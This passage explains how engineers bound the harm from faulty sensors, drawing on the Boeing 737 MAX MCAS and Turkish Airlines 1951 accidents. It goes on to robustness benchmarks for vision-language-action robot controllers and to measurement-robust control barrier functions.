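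For several minutes, the crew successfully corrected the movements. Between the second time the flaps were retracted and the end of the recording, KNKT counted at least 26 automatic nose-down commands and at least 34 nose-up inputs from the pilots. The captain usually brought the stabiliser back to more than 5 degrees from the stop. But with the flaps up, the pilots' switches moved it more slowly than MCAS did. In one case, MCAS moved the stabiliser 1.5 degrees nose-down in six seconds, and the captain needed eight seconds to move it back 1.6 degrees.

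A minute before the end, the captain handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter. The stabiliser was then 5.4 degrees from the stop.

| Seconds before the recording ended | Automatic nose-down movement | First officer's nose-up correction | Distance from the stop after the automatic movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 8 seconds | 1 second | 3.4 degrees |
| 39 | 3 seconds | 5 seconds | 2.9 degrees |
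| 27 | 8 seconds | 2 seconds | 1.3 degrees |
| 11 | 4 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.3 degrees |

The first officer also pulled on the control column, which moves the elevators, the hinged surfaces behind the stabiliser. The recorded force rose from 65 pounds to 103, above the 75 that regulations allow for short periods. The elevators could offset one activation but not the accumulated movement. Eight seconds before the recording ended, the captain's display showed 3,200 feet, and the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute. The pilots could still have reversed the stabiliser given time, but at that rate the aircraft would lose its remaining height in less than 20 seconds.

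The day before, another crew had flown the same aircraft to Jakarta with the same 21-degree offset. After MCAS had activated 12 times, they switched off the stabiliser's electric motor and used the hand-driven trim wheel instead, so MCAS could no longer move the stabiliser.

Boeing had tested unwanted activations in a simulator, but only up to the 0.6-degree limit, and had never simulated repeated ones. Its pilots discussed repetition during development and judged it no worse than a single activation. They reasoned that a crew would undo each movement fully before the next, which amounts to treating *c* in the bound as if it were *A*.

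On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. The Ethiopian investigators' *Final Report B38M (ET-AVJ) southeast of Addis Ababa Ethiopia 10 Mar 2019* (EAIB, 2022) again attributes the loss of control to a false reading from a single angle-of-attack sensor. MCAS pushed the nose down four times, and the crew did not recover from the last. The NTSB (2023) disputed several findings and argued that the investigation had paid too little attention to human performance.

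### What the redesign limits

The redesign that the FAA approved in 2020 limits the total movement MCAS can command. MCAS can now activate only once each time the measured angle rises above the threshold, and it resets only after the angle has fallen well below the threshold. If the pilots use the switch to interrupt an activation, releasing it no longer renews the allowance of at most 2.5 degrees, so MCAS can use only what remains.

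MCAS now also stops moving the stabiliser beyond a reference position, so that the pilots can still control the aircraft with the column alone. The old design had no such limit and moved the stabiliser by the same amount whether the stop was 6 degrees away or 1, much like the robot arm with relative commands.

MCAS now also compares the two sensors and switches itself off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time. The offset on Lion Air 610 was almost four times that threshold. The FAA also required that safe flight after a foreseeable stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure. In effect, *A* must be harmless by itself, whatever the value of *T*.

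A limit on the total needs a rule for when to reset the count, and a faulty sensor may wrongly trigger a reset. In the new MCAS, a reading that stays too high never resets the count, but one that swings up and down could reset it repeatedly. To reduce this risk, the software uses the median of the two current readings and its own previous result. If one sensor reads a steady 2 degrees, the previous result was 2, and the other sensor swings between 0 and 6, the result stays at 2.

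### An ordinary action at the wrong moment

Turkish Airlines flight 1951 crashed because its autothrottle, a conventional system with no AI, reduced the engines to idle, which every airliner does several times a day. On 25 February 2009, the Boeing 737-800 was approaching Amsterdam with its autopilot and autothrottle engaged. According to an early statement by the Dutch Safety Board, the plane was at 1,950 feet when the reading of its left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, jumped to −8 feet. The autothrottle then idled the engines, as it normally does just before touchdown.

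The right altimeter still read correctly, but the left system classed its own false reading as valid and recorded no error, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives. With the engines at idle, the autopilot kept the aircraft on its descent path by raising the nose, and the speed fell. The crew added thrust only when the stall warning sounded, just below 500 feet, according to the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 Feb 2009*. By then it was too late, and nine people died. Besides the altimeter, the Board cited the way air traffic control had brought the aircraft in and the crew's departures from standard procedure, the Flight Safety Foundation reports.

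Limiting the size of the action would not have helped here, because an autothrottle must be able to select idle for landing. Limiting how fast it could reduce thrust would not have helped much either. Even if the engines had taken ten seconds longer to reach idle, they would still have idled for most of the next 1,450 feet of descent. The harm came from the airspeed, which kept falling after the throttles had stopped moving. After bounding the actuator, designers therefore also have to calculate how the system's state changes while the actuator stays in its worst permitted position.

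Whether the crew could recover also depended on when they acted. At 1,950 feet they had room to add thrust and accelerate, but below 500 feet they did not.

### Putting limits on a learned controller

Engineers can place the same kinds of limit between a neural network and the motors it commands. The main advantage is that they can then establish the bound without knowing anything about the network. The bound holds however badly the network responds to a tilted camera, provided that the network cannot change the limit and the motors stay within it.

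*Action clipping* replaces any command outside a permitted range with the nearest value inside it. Suppose a vision-language-action model sends a robot arm ten relative commands per second, and the software clips each of them to 1 centimetre. If someone presses the stop button after three seconds, the arm has moved at most 30 centimetres. If the engineers later double the command rate for smoother motion but leave the clip unchanged, the arm can move 60 centimetres in the same time. A *speed cap* avoids this because it limits the distance per second whatever the command rate.

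A *rate limiter* restricts how quickly a command may change. If a camera gives one false frame, the limiter prevents a sudden jerk, and the next good frame can cancel the error. The limiter does little against a lasting offset, because the command still reaches the same wrong value a moment later.

A *budget on cumulative action* is more useful for lasting errors. For example, an arm might be allowed to move 20 centimetres towards a person before a second sensor has to confirm its position. The budget must count net movement in the harmful direction, because otherwise an arm that makes many small, harmless corrections would use it up and stop unnecessarily. The faulty sensor must not be able to renew the budget, as it could with MCAS.

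Limits on force and speed also fail if they rely on the faulty sensor. If a gripper's force sensor reports half the true force, a software cap of 50 newtons allows 100. If a wheel sensor reports 80% of the true speed, a cap of 1 metre per second allows 1.25. A motor too weak to exceed the limit, or a clutch that slips when the load reaches it, works without a sensor reading.

None of these limits protects against a small movement made at the wrong moment, which is the robot's equivalent of idling the engines too early. A gripper can open above a table and release a cup safely, but the same movement above a staircase can drop the cup on someone, and no later command can undo that.

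Experiments are needed to show how often a learned controller with a bad sensor would reach its actuator limits. The most useful trials would run the same sensor fault under several caps and record both the harm and the share of tasks the robot still completes. They should also separate policies trained with the cap from policies capped only after training, since a cap added later would make the arm move differently than it did during training.

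### When a cap makes things worse

A cap can also weaken the actions that prevent accidents. The warehouse robot in Or's example needs 0.95 metres of clear floor, including 0.45 metres for braking. If a limiter halves its braking power, the braking distance doubles and the robot needs 1.4 metres. But capping the robot at half its usual speed, with full braking power, reduces the distance it needs to about 0.46 metres.

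In a system that is unstable on its own, a cap on the correction can make a tolerable sensor error grow out of control. In the earlier loop, deviations grow by a tenth per step. At a gain of 0.2, a sensor that reads 3 degrees low moves the resting state by 6 degrees, and the loop holds it there with a correction of 0.6 degrees per step. If the correction is capped at 0.5 degrees per step, the loop can hold a deviation of at most 5 degrees, because anything larger grows by more than 0.5 degrees per step. The same sensor error pushes the state past 5 degrees, and then even a perfect sensor could not bring it back.

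One reply is to make the limit depend on direction. The warehouse robot could have a tight limit on speeding up and none on slowing down. If it then detected an obstacle that wasn't there, it would stop needlessly and the warehouse would lose some time. This works only where one direction is reliably safe. On a motorway, sudden full braking can cause a collision from behind. Pushing an aircraft's nose down is the right response to a real stall, but it destroyed the two MAX aircraft, which were not stalling.

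The limit can also depend on the state, so that the system has full authority only where it needs it. The new MCAS bases its limit on the stabiliser's position, which a faulty angle-of-attack sensor cannot alter. The autothrottle on flight 1951 already had such a condition, because it was meant to select idle for landing only close to the ground. But it took the height from the failed altimeter, so a single false reading both triggered the action and satisfied the condition for allowing it. If it had required both altimeters to show a landing height, the correct reading from the right one would have prevented it from selecting idle.

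## How badly do learned robot controllers fail when sensors or calibration are off?

An actuator limit applies whatever the controller does, but how often it is needed depends on how the controller responds to a wrong reading. Nobody can calculate that response in advance for a vision-language-action model (VLA), so researchers introduce a fault and count how many tasks the robot still completes.

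Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-RIG*, tested nine vision-language-action models (VLAs) under eleven kinds of hardware change. They started from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects, for example putting a bowl on a plate. They kept the tasks the same but moved cameras, rotated the arm's commands, changed its timing or resized its gripper pads, each at five levels of severity. The models received no information about these changes. The researchers ran 881,500 simulated episodes.

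Without any fault, the models completed 93.2% of the tasks. Success fell to 91.4% at the mildest level of change, 76.7% at the middle level and 50.9% at the highest. These averages cover eight of the nine models, because the ninth could run only one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks. The researchers chose the severity levels themselves and do not claim that they match the drift of real robots. The averages therefore show how steeply performance falls as the hardware changes, but don't predict how often a robot in a warehouse would fail.

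Success rates don't measure injury either. An episode counts as a failure if the robot hasn't finished the task when time runs out, whatever else happened. With enlarged gripper pads, the arm could still grasp a mug but dropped it on the way to the microwave. In an earlier run, which the group discarded because of a software mistake, one model failed most of its tasks only because it moved at half the intended speed. Both kinds of failure lower the score equally, although only the falling mug might hurt someone. An arm that swings 10 centimetres off its path and still delivers the bowl counts as a success, even if a person's hand would have been in the way. Success rates measure lost performance and may not be adequate for judging safety.

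### Which faults did the most damage

The table gives the results of Cui and colleagues at the middle severity, averaged over the eight models. The rate without faults was 93.2%.

| Hardware change | Size at the middle severity | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed camera moved | 20 degrees around the workspace, and about a fifth nearer or farther | 44.8% |
| Fixed camera twisted on its mount | 10 degrees | 59.6% |
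| Robot's base moved | 5 cm and 10 degrees | 69.2% |
| Camera-to-arm miscalibration | every command rotated by 10 degrees | 75.2% |
| Different camera lens | field of view 8 degrees wider or narrower | 77.7% |
| Different control rate | 50 commands per second instead of 20 | 78.6% |
| Table raised or lowered | 4 cm | 84.6% |
| Gripper pads worn or oversized | 15% | 84.6% |
| Wrist camera shifted | 4 degrees and 1 cm | 89.0% |
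| Commands too strong or too weak | 20% | 90.8% |
| Noise on the reported arm pose | 1 cm and 2 degrees | 93.1% |

The order of the faults by harm depends partly on the sizes that the researchers picked, since there is no common scale for comparing 10 degrees of twist with 4 centimetres of table height. At the highest severity, rotated commands were the most harmful. The models completed only 27.9% of the tasks with a rotation of 25 degrees, slightly fewer than with the camera faults.

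Moving the camera caused more failures than can be explained by objects leaving its view. Cui and colleagues replayed human demonstrations under each altered camera and found that an object needed for the task was out of view in about 5% of the episodes with camera faults. The success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, one of the open models, fell to 23% on one group of tasks after the camera had moved by 35 degrees. Every object was still visible, but from an angle that the model's training had not covered.

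The models also differed widely when the camera was moved, completing between 11.6% and 78.7% of the tasks on average over all five severities. Without faults, they all completed between 84% and 98%, so an ordinary test score is little help in predicting how well a model will cope after somebody knocks its camera.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study on the same tasks, found even larger losses with stronger changes. The success rate of π0, a widely used VLA, fell from 94.2% to 15.8% when the researchers altered the camera view, and to 6.6% when the arm started with its joints at different angles. In the second test, the sensors were working correctly and the arm was just in an unfamiliar position.

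When a wrong reading pushes a robot arm off its usual path, the arm reaches positions that the demonstrations never covered. A learned controller may then choose a bad action even if its next reading is perfect, so one error can lead to more. A thermostat doesn't have this problem, because its rule works equally well at 17 and at 26 °C.

A second camera can limit the damage. Fei and colleagues tested two versions of OpenVLA-OFT with altered camera views. The version with only a fixed camera completed 16.8% of the tasks, while the version that also had a camera on the arm's wrist completed 59.7%. When they blacked out the fixed camera, three models with wrist cameras still completed between 43% and 67% of the tasks.

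Faults can also combine. For example, a single knock could easily move a camera and spoil its calibration. Fei and colleagues applied changes to OpenVLA-OFT in pairs, and success rates were consistently lower than they would be if the changes acted independently. Two independent changes that each left 80% of the normal success rate would together leave 64%. Cui and colleagues tested one fault at a time, so a robot with several faults may do worse than any single row of the table indicates.

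### Why noise on the arm's position did no harm

Most VLAs receive the position and angle of the robot's hand as numbers alongside the camera images. Cui and colleagues added random noise to these numbers, and at the middle severity the models did as well as they did without it (last row of the table).

One reason is that three of the nine models never use the reported position, so noise in it could not affect them. Most of the others relied on it only a little. OpenVLA-OFT still completed 97.0% of one group of tasks, its normal rate, with the reported position completely corrupted. It apparently located the arm in the images instead. The exception was X-VLA, which uses the reported position to choose its targets. Its success rate fell from 97.6% to 77.7% at the highest severity, with noise of 5 centimetres and 8 degrees.

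Noise did more harm when it also reached the low-level controller, which sits below the VLA and turns a command such as "1 centimetre to the left" into joint movements. This controller uses its own measurement of the hand's position, which was always correct in the main experiment. Cui and colleagues then added the noise to the controller as well, using OpenVLA-OFT on the same group of tasks. At 2 centimetres of noise, the model completed 47.0% of the tasks, compared with 96.0% when the noise affected only the numbers sent to the model. At 1 centimetre the figures were 89.0% and 97.2%, and at 5 millimetres there was no visible loss.

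The low-level controller adds the requested movement to the measured position, so a 2-centimetre measurement error sends the hand 2 centimetres off target. The arm ends up in the wrong place even if the VLA ignores the faulty position reading.

This follow-up covered one model and 100 episodes at each noise level, so 2 centimetres is not a general threshold. The main result is also weak evidence about miscalibrated joint sensors. A real joint sensor usually feeds both the model and the low-level controller, and its error is often a constant offset, which does not average out as random noise does. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that their test understates the real fault.

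A controller that ignores a reading is unaffected by errors in it, but also gets no benefit when the reading is right. In *G³VLA*, Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured both effects. They modified two VLAs to use each camera's calibration data, which describe its lens, position and angle. They then gave the modified models correct, slightly wrong or random calibration data while keeping the images correct.

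| Calibration data | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (unmodified model) | 84.6% | 95.9% |
| Correct | 87.0% | 97.0% |
| Slightly wrong | 86.6% | 96.7% |
| Random, in the test only | 79.2% | 90.6% |
| Random, in training and in the test | 83.8% | 94.6% |

"Slightly wrong" means errors of up to 1 centimetre in the camera's position, 1 degree in its angle, 2% in the focal length, and 2 pixels in the centre of the image. These errors lowered performance by only 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points. Random calibration lowered it by 6 to 8 points, even though each set of random values stayed the same throughout an episode. Both models then did worse than if they had never used calibration data. The drop was smaller when the training data also had random calibration, probably because the models learned to rely less on the calibration values.

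Suppose a company has a fleet of robots running the modified π0, and some have calibration data as bad as the random values. Each correctly calibrated robot gains 2.4 points over the unmodified model, and each badly calibrated one loses 5.4. The fleet completes more tasks overall as long as fewer than about 31% of the robots are badly calibrated. For π0.5, the limit is about 17%. This calculation counts only completed tasks, so the limits could change if the badly calibrated robots also failed in more dangerous ways.

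### Faults that the camera cannot show

Training on altered images can make controllers fail less often when the camera view changes. Fei and colleagues further trained OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful demonstrations they had generated in altered scenes. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with changed camera views, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with changed starting positions.

Cui and colleagues compared the resulting model with the ordinary OpenVLA-OFT. Averaged over all severities, the extra training raised success from 59.0% to 78.7% with a moved camera and from 70.1% to 86.7% with a twisted camera. With rotated commands, the retrained model completed 66.3% of the tasks and the original 67.3%. The retrained model was also no better with a shifted wrist camera, because Fei and colleagues had altered only the fixed camera. A test that changed only the fixed camera would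 have made the retrained model look generally robust.

When a fault rotates the arm's commands, the first image is identical to the one the model would see without the fault. The only evidence comes later, when the arm moves in a slightly different direction from the one commanded. To correct for this, a model has to compare the commanded motion with the actual motion, and training on altered images gives it no practice at that.

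Cui and colleagues replayed human demonstrations with the fault present, rotating each command back by exactly the angle needed to cancel it. These replays succeeded about as often as they did without the fault, so a controller that knew the angle could have done the tasks.

Training on altered images can also reduce a controller's success when there is no fault. In a pilot experiment, Cui and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT on demonstrations with randomly placed cameras. The model handled camera faults better on the tasks those demonstrations came from, but it did not improve on faults that leave the image unchanged. On the longest tasks, its success rate without any fault fell to 69%. A different mix of training data brought that rate back up to 85% but lost most of the improvement with altered cameras.

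### Absolute and relative commands

Rotating X-VLA's commands barely reduced its success rate. It completed 96.8% of the tasks on average across the five severities, compared with 97.6% without the fault. On one group of tasks, with a rotation of 25 degrees, it completed 94.6%, while OpenVLA-OFT completed 24.2%.

X-VLA commands absolute positions, whereas the other models command relative movements. Cui and colleagues suggest that an absolute command lets the arm keep correcting the remaining distance, while errors from relative commands can add up. They present this as a hypothesis because X-VLA also differs from the other models in its training data and in how many commands it issues at a time.

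The arithmetic of feedback supports the hypothesis. A hand that moves 25 degrees off course still reaches its target if each step closes half the remaining gap. But OpenVLA-OFT issues eight relative commands for each image. In one sequence the group measured, the hand travelled 4.8 centimetres, so a 25-degree rotation would put it about 2.1 centimetres off before the next image could reveal the error.

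The way the benchmark simulates the fault also favours absolute commands. For X-VLA, the software rotates the movement from the hand to the target but leaves the target in the right place. On a real robot, a wrong camera-to-arm calibration can also misplace the target, for instance when software uses that calibration to convert an object's position in the image into coordinates for the arm. The arm would then follow its command accurately but end up in the wrong place.

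X-VLA also did badly with other faults. When the camera was moved, it completed 29.5% of the tasks on average, half as many as OpenVLA-OFT.

Models with relative commands coped much better when their commands were too strong or too weak. A scaling error of 20% reduced average success only from 93.2% to 90.8%, probably because the models could correct the remaining distance after each movement. An error that adds the same amount to every command is harder to correct because, unlike a scaling error, it does not shrink with the command as the hand approaches its target. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that such a constant error reduced π0's success from 96.0% to 23.0%. The two studies used errors of different kinds and sizes, so the figures are not directly comparable.

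Timing faults also caused failures through the feedback loop. When Cui and colleagues reduced the control rate from 20 commands per second to 5, average success fell to 15.3%. Each command had four times as long to act, so the arm covered about 64% of the requested distance instead of 17%, which almost quadrupled the loop's effective gain. OpenVLA-OFT also received a new image every 1.6 seconds instead of every 0.4 seconds.

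The group then tested which of these changes mattered most for OpenVLA-OFT, which succeeded only a tenth as often as normal at the lower rate. Giving it four times as long to finish raised that to about a fifth. Giving it a new image every 0.4 seconds raised it to four fifths, even though each command still moved the arm too far. Frequent readings can therefore make up for a badly tuned arm, if the readings are accurate.

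Delay caused an even larger drop in performance. In a pilot, commands that reached the arm 0.4 seconds late reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 97% to 1%. The researchers left delay out of the final benchmark because software can remove the problem by waiting until the arm has stopped before choosing a new command. That works in LIBERO, where nothing moves unless the robot moves it, but a car on a motorway cannot stop and wait for up-to-date readings.

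### Constant errors in a satellite's gyroscope

Most of the faults in these robot tests were physical changes to the hardware or random noise. *Imitation Learning for Satellite Attitude Control Under Unknown Perturbations* (Zhang, Peng and Bai, 2025) tested both random and constant errors in the same sensor, a gyroscope. In the simulation, a learned controller had to turn a small satellite until its antenna pointed within 10 degrees of a target. The researchers trained a separate controller for each fault by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards.

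The controller coped with random noise of 0.1 degrees per second. It did badly when the gyroscope had an error of about the same size that stayed constant within each episode but changed between episodes. With drift, it succeeded only at the smallest of the three levels tested. At the middle level, the accumulated drift would typically be only about 0.05 degrees per second after 2,500 seconds, half the size of the random noise the controller could handle.

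Zhang, Peng and Bai think the controller was trained on too few episodes, and so on too few values of the constant error, to learn to handle it. That is plausible, because a simple hand-designed controller could tolerate such an error. Suppose it pushes against the sum of the antenna's pointing error and 20 seconds times the measured rotation rate. The antenna comes to rest when this sum is zero, so a constant gyroscope error of 0.1 degrees per second leaves it 2 degrees off target, well within the 10 degrees allowed. The measurements therefore contained enough information for the task, but the learned controller did not use it well.

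Another constant error caused little trouble. The researchers rotated the satellite's reported orientation by angles of 15, 18 and 21 degrees about its three axes and also made its thrust unreliable. The controller still kept the antenna within 10 degrees of its target 98% of the time. The misalignment was the same in every training episode, so the controller could learn to correct for it, presumably because its rewards depended on where the antenna actually pointed. This learning helps little with a fault that appears after training or a sensor whose error differs between satellites.

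The evidence is limited because the researchers tested each controller from only six starting positions. It suggests that a controller's success with noisy readings is a poor predictor of how it will handle a miscalibrated sensor, even when the noise is larger than the calibration error.

### Training against wrong observations

A more systematic approach is to train a controller against the worst errors that its sensors might make. Huan Zhang and colleagues set out a standard formulation in 2020, the *state-adversarial Markov decision process*. An imaginary opponent replaces the true state *s* with a false reading *ν*(*s*), which it may choose from a permitted set *B*(*s*), for example all values within a distance *ε* of the truth. The controller chooses its action from the false reading, but the next state and the reward depend on the true one. Training then looks for the policy *π* with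 the best worst case:

maximise over *π* the minimum over *ν* of the expected total reward, where each action comes from *π*(*ν*(*s*)) and *ν*(*s*) always lies in *B*(*s*)

The opponent can choose a different error at each step or repeat the same one, so the formulation covers constant offsets and drift as well as noise, as long as they stay within *ε*. It does not cover the frozen thermometer, whose error grows as the room warms.

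The opponent can time its largest error for a dangerous moment, such as when the gripper is over a staircase, while the errors from a loose bracket are not timed to cause harm. A controller trained against such an opponent may therefore be more cautious than it needs to be.

This kind of training normally needs a simulator in which the controller can try out its responses. VLAs mostly learn from recorded demonstrations instead, so Guo and colleagues adapted the idea to recordings. They assume that altering the image or rewording the instruction does not change what the robot should do. If the camera image is blurred, for instance, the bowl is still in the same place and the demonstrated movement is still correct. They therefore also train the model to produce that movement from the altered input.

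At each training step, an algorithm selects one kind of change from a list that includes dead pixels, rotated images and reworded instructions. It favours changes that have recently caused large errors, but also tries ones it has rarely used. To prepare the model for errors in the robot's movements, the training also calculates which small change to the demonstrated movement would increase the model's error the most, and trains the model on that changed movement as well.

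| Fault | π0 | π0 after robustness training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 95.5% |
| Dead pixels | 20.8% | 93.8% |
| Rotated image | 73.3% | 94.4% |
| Shifted image | 74.6% | 92.7% |
| Constant error in every command | 23.0% | 42.3% |
| External force on the arm | 37.1% | 40.8% |

The training worked well for altered images and barely reduced performance when there was no fault. It helped much less against errors in movement. The robot still failed more than half of its tasks when every command had a constant error.

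The assumption that the correct action stays the same does not always hold. Suppose a cup appears 3 centimetres further left in the image. If the camera has shifted, the robot should reach for the same place as before, but if the cup has moved, it should reach further left. A camera shift also moves the table edges in the image, and a network can learn to use them to tell the two cases apart. If the perception software misplaces only the cup, the data may contain nothing that distinguishes this error from a real movement, and then more training on the same data cannot resolve the ambiguity.

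Similarly, a bound on the size of an error may be sensible for a camera's electronics but exclude ordinary errors in its mounting. Besides the listed changes, Guo and colleagues trained against noise of up to about 3% of a pixel's brightness range. Twisting a camera by one degree looks like a small change to a person, but it can change pixels at the edge of a dark object by far more than that.

Guo and colleagues also found evidence that training on altered inputs can sometimes help with movement faults. When they trained π0 only on altered inputs, its success rate with a constant error in every command rose from 23.0% to 37.0%. The gains were much smaller with random errors in the commands. Cui and colleagues found no such benefit for rotated commands, but they tested a different model, and Fei and colleagues' training data did not come from an algorithm that selected the most harmful changes.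 Nobody has yet tested both training methods on the same set of movement faults.

Guo and colleagues also tested their method on a real robot arm, where they disturbed the motor calibration, changed the lighting and altered the camera images in software. On one task, after training on 100 demonstrations, the model with robustness training succeeded in 95% of trials and the ordinary π0 in 65%. They ran only ten trials per task for each kind of disturbance. They left out the external forces used in simulation because these could have damaged the robot.

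## Can a limit on the harm be proved in advance?

A proof can cover every sensor error up to a stated size, whatever its pattern and timing, as long as the proof's assumptions hold. Simulations cover only the faults that researchers thought to simulate, even when they run 881,500 episodes.

The simplest proof of this kind needs three numbers. Let *D* be the deviation, the distance between the state and its target. Suppose that with an accurate sensor the loop shrinks *D* to at most a fraction ρ of its old value at each step. Suppose also that the sensor is never wrong by more than ε, and that an error of that size adds at most *L*ε to the deviation in one step. Then

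*D*(*t*+1) ≤ ρ · *D*(*t*) + *L*ε

and if ρ is less than 1, the deviation settles within

*L*ε / (1 − ρ)

The latest error contributes at most *L*ε, the one before it ρ*L*ε, the one before that ρ²*L*ε, and so on, which adds up to the formula. For a robot with ρ = 0.9, *L* = 0.5 and a sensor that is accurate to within 2 centimetres, each new error adds at most 1 centimetre, so the limit is 10 centimetres. At that distance from its path, the robot recovers at least 1 centimetre per step, which is as much as the worst error can add. A robot that starts within 10 centimetres of its path therefore stays within 10 centimetres, and its designers have to keep the path at least that far from any obstacle. If the robot starts 30 centimetres off its path, it takes at most 22 steps to get within 12 centimetres.

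For the heated room at a feedback gain of 1.5, ρ is 0.6 and *L* is 1.5, so the limit is 3.75 times the thermometer's error. This equals the deviation that the alternating error caused. A designer could use the smaller figure, which applies to a constant offset, only after ruling out every other error pattern.

### Control barrier functions

Nobody can work out ρ for most neural networks. A *control barrier function* avoids this problem by correcting the main controller's commands just before they reach the actuators, without changing the controller.

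The designer first chooses a function *h* of the state that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. For a robot driving towards a wall, *h* can be the distance to the wall in metres. The system must not let *h* shrink faster than α · *h* per second, where α is a constant. With α = 0.5, the robot may approach at 1 metre per second when it is 2 metres away, and at 5 centimetres per second when it is 10 centimetres away. The permitted speed falls to zero at the wall, so the robot never hits it.

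For other systems, write *F* for the rate at which *h* would change without any command, and *G* for the effect of one unit of command. Both depend on the state *x*. A command *u* then has to satisfy

*F*(*x*) + *G*(*x*) · *u* ≥ −α · *h*(*x*)

Many times per second, a small program checks the main controller's command against this rule. It passes the command on unchanged if it satisfies the rule, and otherwise replaces it with the closest command that does. This works like action clipping, with a limit that tightens as the system nears the edge of the safe set.

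The guarantee requires a permitted command in every safe state. A light robot that can stop at once always has one. A loaded truck travelling at full speed 10 centimetres from a wall has not hit it yet, but no command can prevent the collision. The truck's designer has to choose an *h* that counts this state as unsafe, for instance by subtracting the braking distance from the distance to the wall.

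### Adding a margin for sensor error

A barrier function limits the robot's speed based on the measured distance to the wall. If the sensor overestimates that distance by 40 centimetres, the speed limit is still 20 centimetres per second when the robot touches the wall.

*Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) adds a margin for such errors. For the robot at the wall, this amounts to using the shortest distance compatible with the reading. With ε = 0.4 metres and a reading of 2 metres, the permitted speed drops from 1 to 0.8 metres per second, and the robot stops when the sensor reads 0.4 metres. The robot loses 0.4 metres of usable floor if the sensor is accurate, and 0.8 metres if it reads 0.4 metres too short.

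The general rule uses the estimated state *x̂*:

*F*(*x̂*) + *G*(*x̂*) · *u* − ε · (*L*₁ + *L*₂ · |*u*|) ≥ −α · *h*(*x̂*)

Here *L*₁ limits how much *F* and α*h* together can change per unit of error in the state, and *L*₂ does the same for *G*. Any command that satisfies this stricter rule also satisfies the original one at every state within ε of the estimate. The term with *L*₂ grows with the size of the command, because an error in the estimated state can also make the predicted effect of the command wrong. The controller therefore has to avoid large commands as well as the edge of the safe set.

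Sometimes no command satisfies the rule. Suppose a drone flies forward at a fixed speed and can only steer sideways. A pole ahead appears to be 10 centimetres to the right of its course, but the reading may be off by 20 centimetres. The pole could therefore be 10 centimetres to the left, in which case steering left to avoid it would make a collision more likely. In the formula, this happens when ε*L*₂ is at least as large as |*G*|. Every command then increases the error term by at least as much as it can improve safety, so the rule holds only if the drone would be safe without steering.

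Designers can use this condition to calculate how accurate the sensor must be at each point of the safe set. The tolerable error is half what it first appears to be from the rule, because the estimate may be ε away from the true state, and the controller must then allow for states another ε beyond the estimate.

In practice, engineers often let the program break the rule, with a large penalty, when it finds no permitted command. The program then always returns a command, but Dean and colleagues acknowledge that the command may not keep the system safe.

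### Tests on a Segway

Dean and colleagues tried their method on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled platform that falls over unless its motors keep correcting it. The safe set defined how far and how fast the platform was allowed to tilt. The researchers subtracted a constant 0.2 from the measured tilt (about 11 degrees if the unit was radians). The platform left the safe set with an ordinary barrier function but stayed inside it with the robust version.

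They then replaced the direct measurement with estimates of the platform's position and tilt from a model trained on 800 images from a virtual camera. The robust controller assumed an error of at most 0.2. The ordinary version failed again, although its largest error was only 0.183. The robust version stayed safe with a largest error of 0.201, slightly more than the assumed limit, so the proof did not cover this run. The controller probably had some margin because it allows for the largest assumed error at every moment, and the actual error was usually smaller.

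Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) repeated the test in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* on a real Segway, which was not allowed to cross a line at the 2-metre mark. To brake, a Segway must first lean back, which requires its wheels to roll briefly further forward. The researchers therefore counted a state as safe only if a simple backup controller could take over at that moment, keep the Segway behind the line for the next second, and bring it to a state from which the controller could keep it upright.

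In simulation, they made the position estimate lag 0.4 metres behind the true position and drove the Segway towards the line at 1 metre per second. The ordinary version crossed the line after 3 seconds, while the robust version stopped in time. On the real Segway, a camera system estimated the position, and they chose 0.4 metres as the error bound after comparing the estimates with motion-capture measurements. The ordinary version crossed the line after 6.7 seconds, while its estimated position was still behind the line. With the robust version, both the estimated and the true position stayed behind the line.

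Each result comes from a single simple scenario, so the tests show that the method can work on a real machine but give little evidence of how often it would fail. The guarantee also depends on limits on how fast *F*, *G* and *h* can change, and both groups estimated at least some of these limits by calculating slopes at sampled states and taking the largest. If the slope is steeper somewhere between the samples, the true limit is higher and the proof no longer applies.

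### What happens beyond the assumed error

If the real error is larger than ε, the 2020 theorem gives no guarantee at all. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, proposed a rule that fails more gradually. The error term in their rule does not contain ε:

*F*(*x̂*) + *G*(*x̂*) · *u* ≥ −α · *h*(*x̂*) + γ₁ · |*G*(*x̂*)| + γ₂ · |*G*(*x̂*)|²

The designer can choose the positive constants γ₁ and γ₂ without knowing how large the sensor error can be, but the guarantee depends on the actual error. Up to a first threshold, the system stays in the original safe set. Above it, the system may leave that set but stays in an enlarged one, which grows with the error. The general theorem covers errors only up to a second threshold. Under the stronger assumption that the controller's commands change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the estimated state, an enlarged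 set exists for errors of any size.

Suppose a robot approaches a line on the floor with α = 0.5, and γ₁ and γ₂ add up to 0.1. Its permitted speed is then 0.1 less than half the measured distance, so it stops when the sensor reads 20 centimetres. With an error of up to 20 centimetres the robot doesn't cross the line, and with an error of 30 centimetres it crosses by at most 10 centimetres. This guarantee is useful if the floor behind the line is empty. If there is a wall at the line, the enlarged set includes positions where the robot has hit the wall, so the designer has to draw the line some distance in front of it.

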